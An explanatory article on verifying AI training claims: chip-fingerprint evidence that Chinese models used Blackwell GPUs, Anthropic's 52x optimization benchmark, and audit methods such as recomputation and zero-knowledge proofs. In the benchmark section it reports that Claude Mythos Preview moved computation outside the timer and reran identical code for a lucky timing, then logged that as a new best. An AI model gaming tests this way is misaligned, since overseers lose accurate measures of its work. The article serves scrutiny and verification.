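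Several reports allege that Chinese developers got restricted Nvidia chips despite US curbs. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (in Vietnamese) lists a November 2025 report that the startup INF Tech was using about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia. The next month, The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, and DeepSeek didn't respond, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

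US officials then made similar claims. In February 2026 one said the US government believed DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, possibly in Inner Mongolia. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had acquired servers with GB300s and also used GB300s in Thailand.

These accounts describe routes and places, which no analysis of a model could reveal, but they are hard to check because the sources are anonymous or the evidence is secret. Summaries of them also disagree on details. Kasanmascheff gives the number of chips in The Information's report as about 2,000, and Soha says DeepSeek allegedly gained access to the chips through data centers in other countries, without mentioning dismantled servers. Nvidia's denial is also hard to assess, because the company may well have seen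 no evidence of smuggling, but smugglers would try to hide it.

Instead of smuggling in chips, a Chinese company can log in to a data center in Malaysia or Thailand and train there. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, says the export controls restrict "where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A report that a company used Blackwell chips can therefore be true even if no chip entered China.

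### How starting values depend on the chip

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published technical evidence that anyone can examine. His Unemployment Labs study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, uses only the weights (parameters) of publicly released models. It relies on a hardware fingerprint, a numerical pattern that depends on the type of chip that produced it.

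The pattern arises before training begins, during initialization, when software fills the model with small random numbers. These numbers only look random, because a program called a generator computes them from the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. On GPUs, PyTorch uses a version of the Philox generator that produces four 32-bit numbers at once, as *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) explains. Philox computes each number from the seed and a counter, without needing the previous number, so thousands of threads running in parallel on a GPU can each produce their own sequence.

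The number of threads that share the job depends on the chip. For large tables of weights, PyTorch multiplies the number of processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, by the number of threads each can hold. Each processor can hold 2,048 threads on both Hopper and Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*.

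| Chips | Processors | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 (SXM), H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

DePue illustrates the consequence with a much smaller example. If 48 workers share the job, worker 1 puts its first number at position 1, then skips ahead by 48 each time, putting the next two at positions 49 and 97. With only 40 workers, the same three numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81.

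| Position | With 48 workers | With 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
| 40 | Worker 40, first number | Worker 40, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

The two lists are identical for the first 40 positions and differ after that, so only small tables of weights come out the same on every chip. V3's vocabulary table has a row of 7,168 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and a Hopper chip's threads fill fewer than 38 of those rows before they start again.

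Other researchers had run into this effect before anyone used it to identify chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) is about repeating training runs exactly on different GPUs. In its experiments, PyTorch's random numbers agreed across GPUs for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 one older GPU deviated from the others. The paper calls this GPU a T40, presumably meaning Nvidia's T4. The T4 has 40 processors with 1,024 threads each, or 40,960 threads in total, so the lists diverged where the explanation predicts.

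Training then changes most of the starting values, but some survive. Developers reserve some rows of the vocabulary table for symbols that never appear in the training text, so training leaves those rows unchanged. Other weights change but keep a faint resemblance to their starting values, which statistical tests can detect across millions of weights.

### Finding the seed and the chip

To read the pattern, DePue had to find both the seed and the layout, or how the numbers were spread over threads. He searched about 6 trillion combinations for ones that gave the surviving values, then tested the best candidates on weights he had kept out of the search.

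With so many attempts, some wrong combinations will match fairly well by luck. DePue measures the strength of a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations above what unrelated numbers would give. For an ordinary correlation r over n independent values, this is

sigma = r × √n

A correlation of 0.02 would reach 100 sigma over 25 million weights, so even faint traces can be strong evidence. Unemployment Labs expects the best accidental match among 6 trillion to reach about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious, since the largest of 6 trillion normally distributed scores should be a little above 7. The strongest matches for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test the study reports reaches 20.

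If the calculations are right, the pattern is therefore not a coincidence. It could still have a different cause, such as another chip with the same layout, which no level of statistical significance can rule out.

DePue then ran unmodified PyTorch on real chips. DeepSeek-V3 and the later V4-Flash share a seed, which makes them easy to compare. The row-by-row results come from *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, a Russian news report on the study.

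| Model | Chip in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | All 57,344 surviving values reproduced |
| DeepSeek-V3 | B300 | No match |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B300 | Of 469 rows, 445 identical bit for bit, 16 strongly correlated, 8 partly changed by training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | H100 | No match |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 | All 13 surviving rows matched |

The 57,344 figure is exactly eight rows of V3's table (8 × 7,168), which is consistent with unused tokens keeping their starting values. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. DePue chose the 469 rows, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because each row contains thousands of numbers and even one exact match would be practically impossible with the wrong seed or layout.

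The study also includes 24 models whose developers have said which hardware they used, and the fingerprint matched what they said every time. If these models are typical, we can be 95% confident that the method is right at least 88% of the time. The strength of the evidence for Blackwell in particular depends on how many of the 24 used it. One that did is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the method finds 152 processors.

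### Six models from four companies

The four companies' models switch from the Hopper pattern to a Blackwell one within a few months of each other.

| Company | Latest main model with the Hopper pattern | Models with a Blackwell pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026, B200/B300), V4-Pro (April 2026, GB200/GB300) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026, GB200/GB300), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026, GB200/GB300) |
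| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026, B200/B300) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026, GB200/GB300) |

The six models probably come from five training runs, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has the Hopper pattern in most of its weights and the B200/B300 pattern in a small part. Moonshot posted it six weeks before K3 and presumably made it by adding new weights to an older model on a newer machine.

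Some details fit the earlier allegations. Kratsios named GB300s in July, and K3's pattern matches the one GB200s and GB300s share. DeepSeek's two V4 models have different patterns. If both come from Nvidia chips, the company had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system, which a single delivery of 2,000 identical chips would not explain.

Unemployment Labs found only the Hopper pattern in the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. This doesn't rule out that these companies used Blackwell, for the same reason that the other six readings don't prove Blackwell use.

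### The chip that started the model

The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting values. Initialization is a tiny part of the work, and a developer can save its result and train on a different cluster. Unemployment Labs says in its summary that the pattern supports, "without proving", the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. It is less careful in its list of findings, where it calls the models "Blackwell-trained", and many headlines used the same term.

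Such a switch is probably uncommon. Training software normally creates the starting values on the machines that will do the training, and a developer has little reason to do otherwise. The 24 known cases support this too. Their developers announced the chips used for training, while DePue's method identifies the chips used for initialization. If companies often switched between the two, some of the 24 results should have differed from the announcements. The inference is therefore probably right for most of the six models, though a company with only a few Blackwell chips might have used them for small experiments and later moved a promising model to its Hopper cluster.

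A company could also make the opposite switch. If it initialized a model on Hopper in 2025 and continued training it on Blackwell in 2026, the model would still have the Hopper pattern.

The method also can't distinguish chips with the same number of processors. The H800, the SXM version of the H100 and the H200 all have 132, so the Hopper pattern in V3 doesn't show that DeepSeek used the H800s it named rather than H100s or H200s. If it had secretly used some of the 10,000 H100s that SemiAnalysis attributes to it, the weights would show the same pattern. The fingerprint therefore does little to settle the original dispute about V3, although it is evidence against the use of the A100s in the first table, which have 108 processors.

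### Could the chips have been AMD's?

A chip from another manufacturer can reproduce the Blackwell layout. AMD's MI300X has 304 processors, which AMD calls compute units. When DePue tested one with only 148 or 152 active, it reproduced the layouts of the B200 and GB200 families.

Nvidia and AMD chips round some of the random numbers differently, which makes it possible to tell the manufacturers apart for V4-Flash. The two produce different results for 377 of the surviving values. Of these, 363 match Nvidia, none match AMD, and 14 match neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly.

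This test doesn't work for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, since a company would have had to set up every chip that took part in initialization in the same odd way. That argument is stronger for MiniMax-M3 than for the other four. The pattern in those four has 152 processors, exactly half of the MI300X's 304, so a company might produce it by splitting each chip into two equal parts, without trying to imitate another chip. But all four companies would have needed AMD hardware that matched a Blackwell processor count, and nobody has reported that they had it. AMD's chip also requires a license for export to China, so if they did use it, regulators would face much the same question about a different supplier.

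### Where the chips were, and who owned them

A model's weights don't depend on the country where the chip was, so DePue doesn't claim that anyone smuggled chips or broke the law. Unemployment Labs says only that nobody has reported a US license for shipping such chips to these companies.

As far as Tom's Hardware can tell, Chinese companies can currently rent Blackwell hardware legally in other countries. But guidance from the US Commerce Department, dated 31 May 2026, covers exports to companies outside China if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in China. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese developer may therefore need a license to receive chips it bought, even though its parent could rent the same chips from a Malaysian firm. Lawyers would have to check contracts and shipping records to find out who owned the machines.

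Blackwell chips are also physically present in China. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) mentions B300s found exposed on China Telecom's network. This makes it more plausible that a developer there could get some, but it doesn't link any of them to a particular model.

### How many chips the runs needed

Because the fingerprint doesn't show how many chips were used, Unemployment Labs estimated the size of each cluster with the run-time formula. It used each model's active parameters and tokens, assuming an MFU of 35% and a run of two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash). It also assumed that the chips that initialized a model also trained it.

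Unemployment Labs revised its estimates, so two sets of results are circulating. A version of the study dated 12 November gives the lower set. Most press accounts, including Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*, give the higher set, so it may be the more recent.

| Training run | Lower set | Higher set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | – |
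| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 3,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | – |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | – |
| All five | 6,600–9,250 (sum) | About 12,000 (range 7,000–22,000) |

The uncertainty is much wider than the gap between the two sets, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. Even in the lower set, the full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips. The Vanguard reports that the authors are not confident in the estimates, which depend on assumptions that no one can confirm from the weights.

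As a check, Unemployment Labs applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The match is limited evidence for the method, because the assumed MFU of 35% is the figure V3's published numbers imply, and the estimate also depends on knowing how long the run took. At 35% of the BF16 peak, a run of six to eight weeks gives about 2,000 to 2,600 chips, but a run of two to three months, the assumption for most of the newer models, would give only 1,200 to 1,800.

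The cost estimates have the same weakness. Unemployment Labs derived a price of about $70,000 per GPU from a Wall Street Journal report on about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia, which cost over $2.5 billion in total. With the lower chip counts, the largest clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million each. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* gives $200 million to $300 million, which fits the higher counts. These are purchase prices, so a company that rented its chips for three months would have paid much less.

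### Who has checked the study

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he hasn't named them. Both companies compete with the four developers in the study, and without the researchers' names or a written account of their checks, outsiders can't give their approval much weight.

Reports differ on how much of the material is public. Kasanmascheff writes that DePue offers reviewers his scripts, data and test outputs on request. According to Soha, the code is public, but an analysis by New Runtime on 14 November found that it included data for only five sets of weights, and none for V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. The same article says no outside group had yet repeated all the tests on physical GPUs. The Vanguard found no comment from the companies in the sources it reviewed. Nvidia's "far-fetched" comment was a reply to the smuggling report a year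 earlier and doesn't address the fingerprint.

The absence of a replication two or three days after publication means little, and the key test is cheap compared with anything else that outsiders can do about a large training run. It has five steps:

1. Download V4-Flash from DeepSeek, so that the weights don't come from DePue.
2. Look for rows that belong to unused tokens, without relying on his list of 469.
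3. Rent a B300 and an H100, and run the same version of PyTorch on both with the seed he reports.
4. Compare the output with the rows bit for bit.
5. Repeat the comparison with several wrong seeds, which should all fail.

If the B300 reproduces hundreds of rows and the H100 reproduces none, the central result for V4-Flash is correct, whether or not one trusts its author. Outsiders don't need to repeat the search through 6 trillion combinations, because a correct seed is easy to verify once found.

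Publishing the method has made it less reliable for future models. DePue could calculate what each layout would produce before he tried the real chips, so a developer can do the same and give a model trained on Blackwell the starting values of a Hopper chip. A developer could erase the pattern even more easily by generating the random numbers in pieces of at most 40,960, which made them agree on all the GPUs in the 2024 paper. The companies in the study had no known reason to do either before November 2026, so these six readings are more trustworthy than later ones will be.

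### Claims of training on Chinese chips

Conversely, some developers or suppliers want it known that a model was trained on Chinese hardware. For example, a Huawei-led team reportedly post-trained DeepSeek V4-Pro on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Post-training is the later stage that turns a model trained on general text into a useful assistant.

The claim doesn't conflict with the Blackwell pattern in V4-Pro. Post-training starts from a model that has already been trained, so it leaves the starting values of unused rows unchanged. V4-Pro could have been pre-trained entirely on Nvidia chips and post-trained on Huawei chips, in which case "trained on Huawei chips" would be true only of post-training. If the team post-trained its own copy of the released model, that work wasn't part of how DeepSeek made V4-Pro.

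The compute used for post-training varies widely. DeepSeek reported that it took 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours, while Epoch AI roughly estimates that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost nearly a fifth as much as V3 itself. Without the number of tokens and the run time, an outsider can't tell whether 1,000 chips ran a large job or a demonstration.

DeepSeek's Ascend libraries make the claim more plausible, but the company released them five months after V4-Pro, and their existence doesn't show that anyone used them for a particular run. Better evidence would be a description detailed enough for another team with 1,000 Ascends to repeat the post-training and time it.

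Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one type of work, and a superpod is a large group of chips with fast links between them. The phrase doesn't identify the chips' manufacturer or country of origin. Google's TPUs are also ASICs, so readers can only infer from context that the chips were Chinese. Soha says Meituan developed the chips itself, but the quoted phrase doesn't establish that.

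Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the LongCat-2.0 weights. This is consistent with Meituan's statement, but Nvidia-trained models can also lack the fingerprint for ordinary reasons. The developer may have created the starting values on the computer's main processor, which doesn't use GPU threads, or with software other than PyTorch. Training may have changed every row, or the developer may have replaced the unused rows before release. DePue found no fingerprint in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash either, although his clearest result came from V4-Flash.

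The weight of a missing fingerprint depends on how often this happens. Suppose an outsider considers it equally likely that Meituan used Nvidia chips or other chips, and that half of all Nvidia-trained models leave no readable pattern. The probability that Meituan used other chips then rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 67%

If only 5% of Nvidia-trained models left no pattern, it would rise to 95%. The 24 known cases don't show which figure is closer, because they measure only how often the method is right when it gives a reading. Someone could find out by running the method on every open model known to have been trained on Nvidia chips and counting how many show no pattern.

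A positive match would be much stronger evidence for Meituan. If the software for its chips also spreads random numbers according to the number of processors, LongCat-2.0 may contain a pattern produced by those chips. If Meituan published the seed and named the chip, anyone with access to one could try to reproduce the surviving values, as DePue did with the B300.

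## Claims whose code and cluster are private

Unlike DeepSeek and Meituan, which released model weights that outsiders can examine, Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so outsiders have to start from its published descriptions to check its claims. Its best-known speedup figures measure how well Claude can optimize other code. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made a piece of training code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

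### What the 52× measures

Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites, runs and times the code, then tries again. In the system card for Opus 4, a document about the model's tests and risks, Anthropic describes the task in one line as optimizing a "CPU-only small language model training implementation". A CPU is a computer's main processor. The description doesn't include the starting code, the type of CPU or the size of the model being trained.

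The scores come from the system cards for Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran each test 30 times.

| Who optimized the code | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.9× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0× |
| Human expert (reference solution) | 4× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9× |

The 52× speedup is better evidence of how slow the starting code was than of what is possible in frontier training. Better code alone can produce a speedup that large only if the starting code ran at less than 2% of the processor's peak rate (1/52 ≈ 1.9%). Code that slow is easy to write for a CPU. On a processor with 16 cores that can each handle eight numbers at once, a program that uses one core and handles one number at a time reaches at most 1/128 of the peak. A large training run at 30–50% MFU can gain at most a factor of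 2 to 3.3 from better code. It also has to move data between thousands of chips, which a CPU-only task does not require. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup".

A speedup multiple means little by itself, as a second task from the same set of tests shows. In that kernel-optimization task, Anthropic estimates that an expert needs about one hour to reach a 4× speedup, eight hours to reach 200× and 40 hours to reach 300×. The score also depends on the scaffold, the software through which the model runs code and uses tools. Opus 4.6's best kernel speedup was 190× with the standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one.

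Anthropic suggests comparing the models with each other and with the human expert, since all of them worked on the same task. Mythos Preview's speedup is far larger than the expert's, and Anthropic calls the model "superhuman" at this part of research. But the expert reached 4× in less than a day, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how long a human would need to reach 52×. It might take a few days if gains came as quickly as in the kernel task, where going from 4× to 200× takes seven more hours.

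Outsiders also have to trust the scoring. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, so the timer recorded only the lookup of a finished answer. Anthropic excluded trials that failed validation, and people checked the highest-scoring trials. The card doesn't say how many trials were excluded. An average also includes lower-scoring trials, which were checked mainly by automatic review of the transcripts. In other optimization work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky timing. It then recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its typical result was about 7.58. The 1.4% difference is tiny compared with a 52× speedup, but it is larger than some of the improvements that set NanoGPT speedrun records.

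If a forecaster counted the 52× speedup as algorithmic progress, it would equal 3.6 years of progress at the usual rate of 3× a year. Anthropic's estimates of the real effect are much smaller. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. According to METR, Anthropic estimated that this gain sped up overall progress by a factor of less than 2.

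### An open version of the test

Anyone with access to a Claude model can set up a similar task.

1. Choose a public, unoptimized program that trains a small language model on a CPU, and fix the machine, the data and the target loss.
2. Measure how much faster the program gets with the compiler's standard optimization settings. Any further gain is the model's contribution.
3. Give the model a fixed budget of time and tokens, and repeat the test about 30 times.
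4. Retime each final program from start to finish in a separate process, with a new seed and new data. A program that has moved work outside the timer, or stored an answer in advance, then loses its advantage.
5. Publish every score, including the failures, along with the code.

Testing public models on an open task can't confirm the 52× speedup, because the starting code is different, but it can show whether they reach speedups of this size on ordinary slow code. Testing two generations of models is more informative. Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.5 on the private task, so a similar ratio on an open task would support Anthropic's account of the trend.

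METR ran a related test on a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. METR had access to the model for ten business days and could read its reasoning. One task was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public contest. In findings that Anthropic reproduces in the model's system card, METR says Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but it gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic trained the models specifically for tasks of this kind, so the result may overstate their general research ability. On two tasks that required more judgment, Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level.

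The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark reports scores only for older models. New results from outsiders would be useful, because Anthropic didn't run its own task on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic no longer considers such tests informative, since recent models have passed the highest human baselines on many of them.

### Recomputing parts of a private run

A claim about a developer's own large training run is harder to test because no open task resembles it closely enough. If the developer cooperates, an auditor can use recomputation, repeating recorded parts of the run to check whether they give the recorded result.

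1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's data. It also records the order of the training data, the random seeds and the software settings.
2. The developer publishes a hash of each record. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes it, so the developer can't swap records later without detection.
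3. The auditor draws segments of the run at random.
4. For each segment, the auditor loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor draws n of them, the probability of catching at least one is

probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 5% false segments and 60 draws, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

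| Share of false segments | Chance of catching one in 60 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The number of draws hardly depends on the length of the run, which makes the method affordable for large models. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 235,000 steps, or 2,350 segments of 100 steps. Repeating 60 of them on 2,048 H800s would take 33 hours and cost about $136,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Storage is a bigger burden, since the parameters alone, at two bytes each, would fill 3.2 petabytes over 2,350 checkpoints. Shorter segments would make the audit cheaper but require more checkpoints.

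Random checks work poorly against a developer who concentrates the deception in a few segments. Suppose a company trained on twice as many tokens as it announced and hid all the extra training in one recorded segment of 100 steps. An auditor who checked 60 of the 2,350 segments at random would find that segment only 2.6% of the time. The auditor should also check segments with unusually large parameter changes, and should always check the first segment to confirm that the starting values come from the recorded seed and not from an existing model.

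### Why an honest recomputation may not match

Two honest runs of the same segment can end with different parameters because the order of additions affects the rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But if the computer first adds 1 to −65,504, the result rounds back to −65,504, because FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

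The circuits that multiply matrices add many products at once, and chip designs differ in the order of the additions and in the digits they keep. In another example from *Hawkeye*, the four products are 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. Their exact sum is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returns 0.0020, but an Nvidia L40S returns 0. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so such differences can accumulate until the parameters from the two chips clearly diverge.

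An auditor could accept small differences, but nobody has shown how large a tolerance is safe against a developer who deliberately hides changes within it. Using the same type of chip doesn't guarantee identical results, because standard software may add numbers in a different order each time. Forcing a fixed order slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Where engineers also split individual layers across chips, the available settings for a fixed order cut the bandwidth between those chips by 64–89%.

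*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava et al., 2024) describes an earlier method for cases where the developer and the auditor use different chips. The developer computes at higher precision than the model needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the small differences between chips. A value close to the boundary between two rounded numbers can still round differently on each chip, so the developer records which way it was rounded and the auditor rounds it the same way.

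The main overhead is storage, which Badash and colleagues describe as high. In a rough calculation for DeepSeek-V3, storing one bit for every number leaving each of its 58 expert layers would add 3.3 terabytes per training step, or nearly 800 petabytes over the whole run. Compression would reduce this considerably, because only values near a boundary need an entry.

*Hawkeye*, published in March 2026, avoids the need for these records by reproducing a GPU's arithmetic exactly on a CPU. Nvidia doesn't fully document that arithmetic, so Badash and colleagues worked it out by running chosen inputs. To find the order of additions, they placed huge numbers that cancel each other among tiny ones. The tiny numbers are lost to rounding unless the chip adds the huge ones together first. Trying every possible group of positions reveals the order, and similar tests reveal how the chip rounds. The resulting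 simulator matched the GPU's output in every tested multiplication of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

The tests covered three Nvidia generations (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace) but not Blackwell. The auditor has to know which GPU the developer used. The simulator reproduces only matrix multiplication, so the auditor also needs other software for the remaining operations and a record of the order in which chips combined their gradients. Speed is likely to limit the simulator's use too. At a billion simulated operations per second, one such multiplication would take over two minutes, while an H100 can do it in as little as 0.14 milliseconds. An auditor would probably use the simulator to check selected multiplications and use GPUs for whole segments.

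### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Recomputation requires the developer to show an auditor its model and data, which most companies would refuse to do. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For example, a developer could prove that a run stayed below a certain number of FLOP while keeping the model's design secret.

Existing proof systems are far too slow to prove a whole training run. The fastest one that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list takes up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. They cite an earlier estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. The systems also convert the model to simpler arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed.

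In the 2026 proposal, training happens outside the proof, which covers only a random sample of the numbers from a step the auditor picks later. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting parameters. During training, the software hashes intermediate results in every layer, and an independent device records the traffic between servers. Once the auditor has picked a step, the developer repeats it on GPUs and proves that each sampled number follows from its inputs and agrees with the published hashes. By the same formula as for drawing segments, if 1% of the numbers are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses them all with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

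Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have tested some parts of this design, but nobody has built the whole system.

| Part | Status | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic, 7 billion parameters, eight H100s | Tested | 1.6–8.2% overhead |
| Hashing intermediate results with current code | Tested | 1.6–3.3% overhead |
| Hashing with better code | Estimated | 0.5–1.5% overhead |
| Total for Llama 3.1 405B | Estimated | About 2–10% overhead |
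| Proof of a backward pass with at least a million parameters | Never demonstrated | – |
| Deployable proof of concept | Projected | About 36 months |

With the current hashing code, the total overhead would be 3.2–11.5%, so the promised single-digit overhead depends partly on code that doesn't exist yet. The most serious gap is the backward pass, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the riskiest milestone. They say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the method. They cite older systems that prove backward passes in larger models, so the risk is presumably in proving them for the arithmetic GPUs actually use. They list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't verify a run like DeepSeek-V3's even if everything else worked.

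### Proving the time and the chips

Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs both test whether a recorded computation produces the recorded model. This is most of what an outsider needs to check a claim about algorithmic efficiency, because they can calculate the compute from the number of parameters and tokens. However, the proof doesn't depend on how long the run took or how many chips the developer used, so it can't verify either.

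Published hashes can set an upper limit on how long a training run took if the auditor contributes something unpredictable. A hash shows that a file existed by a certain date, but the developer could have trained slowly in secret and then released the hashes at a faster pace. In the zero-knowledge proposal, the auditor randomly chooses the data for the first training step, and every later checkpoint depends on the result. The developer therefore can't start the recorded run before the auditor's choice, so the run can't have taken longer than the time between that choice and the final hash. This limit doesn't cover earlier experiments or the number of chips.

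Exact arithmetic could also provide some evidence of which chips were used. An auditor could compare recorded intermediate results with simulations of several GPU types. If only the Hopper simulation matched, a chip with Hopper's arithmetic probably performed that training step. The weight fingerprint, by contrast, identifies only the chip that created the starting values. It is unclear how well this comparison would separate similar chips. Badash and colleagues say the Ada Lovelace chips they tested follow the same structure as Ampere, but in their own example, one chip from each generation is tested and the results differ. An H800 and an H100 probably round identically, in which case the comparison could not tell them apart.

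Other records deal with time and hardware more directly, but each requires trust in someone.

| Record | What it can add | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hardware reports | The type of each reporting chip and the software it ran | The manufacturer, its supply chain and the secrecy of its keys |
| Power records | When a cluster was busy and roughly how large it was | The meter, and assumptions about what else used the power |
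| Job logs | Start and end times, and the machines assigned to the run | Whoever keeps the logs |

In a signed hardware report, also called an attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key built in by its manufacturer. Enough dated reports would be the most direct evidence of which chips took part in training. They can't show that no other chips did, so a developer could leave out half of its cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies make such hardware, which is a problem for international agreements in particular. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. In the meantime, they propose signed reports from network cards in existing clusters, though they consider these weaker than a recording device that the auditor owns and installs.

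Power records could show that a developer used more chips than it reported. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling (an assumed figure), a cluster of 2,048 needs about 2.9 megawatts and one of 4,096 needs 5.7. A meter outside the developer's control would show the difference, provided the building was used for nothing else at the time. Power records alone can't distinguish many small chips from fewer large ones.

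Job logs contain the information needed to check a speedup claim, but the developer can edit them. They are much better evidence if a cloud company keeps them, or if their dates match published hashes and readings from an independent power meter.

### What embedded evaluators could check

The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Whether these evaluators may check speedup claims depends on the terms of their access.

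METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how limited an outside review can be. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. In the findings that Anthropic reproduces, METR says it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also treated Anthropic's method of calculating productivity gains as out of scope, although it suspects that staff overestimated how much Mythos Preview helped them. Anthropic has internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but redacts many of them from its public risk report.

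To check the 52× speedup, an embedded evaluator would need the starting code, the same type of machine, and the transcripts of all trials, including the excluded ones. Retiming the programs would be quick because they train a small model on a CPU. For a claim about a large training run, the evaluator would need the job logs and checkpoints, enough chips to repeat some segments, and the right to choose which ones. In both cases, outsiders would benefit only if the evaluator could publish a result that contradicted the company.
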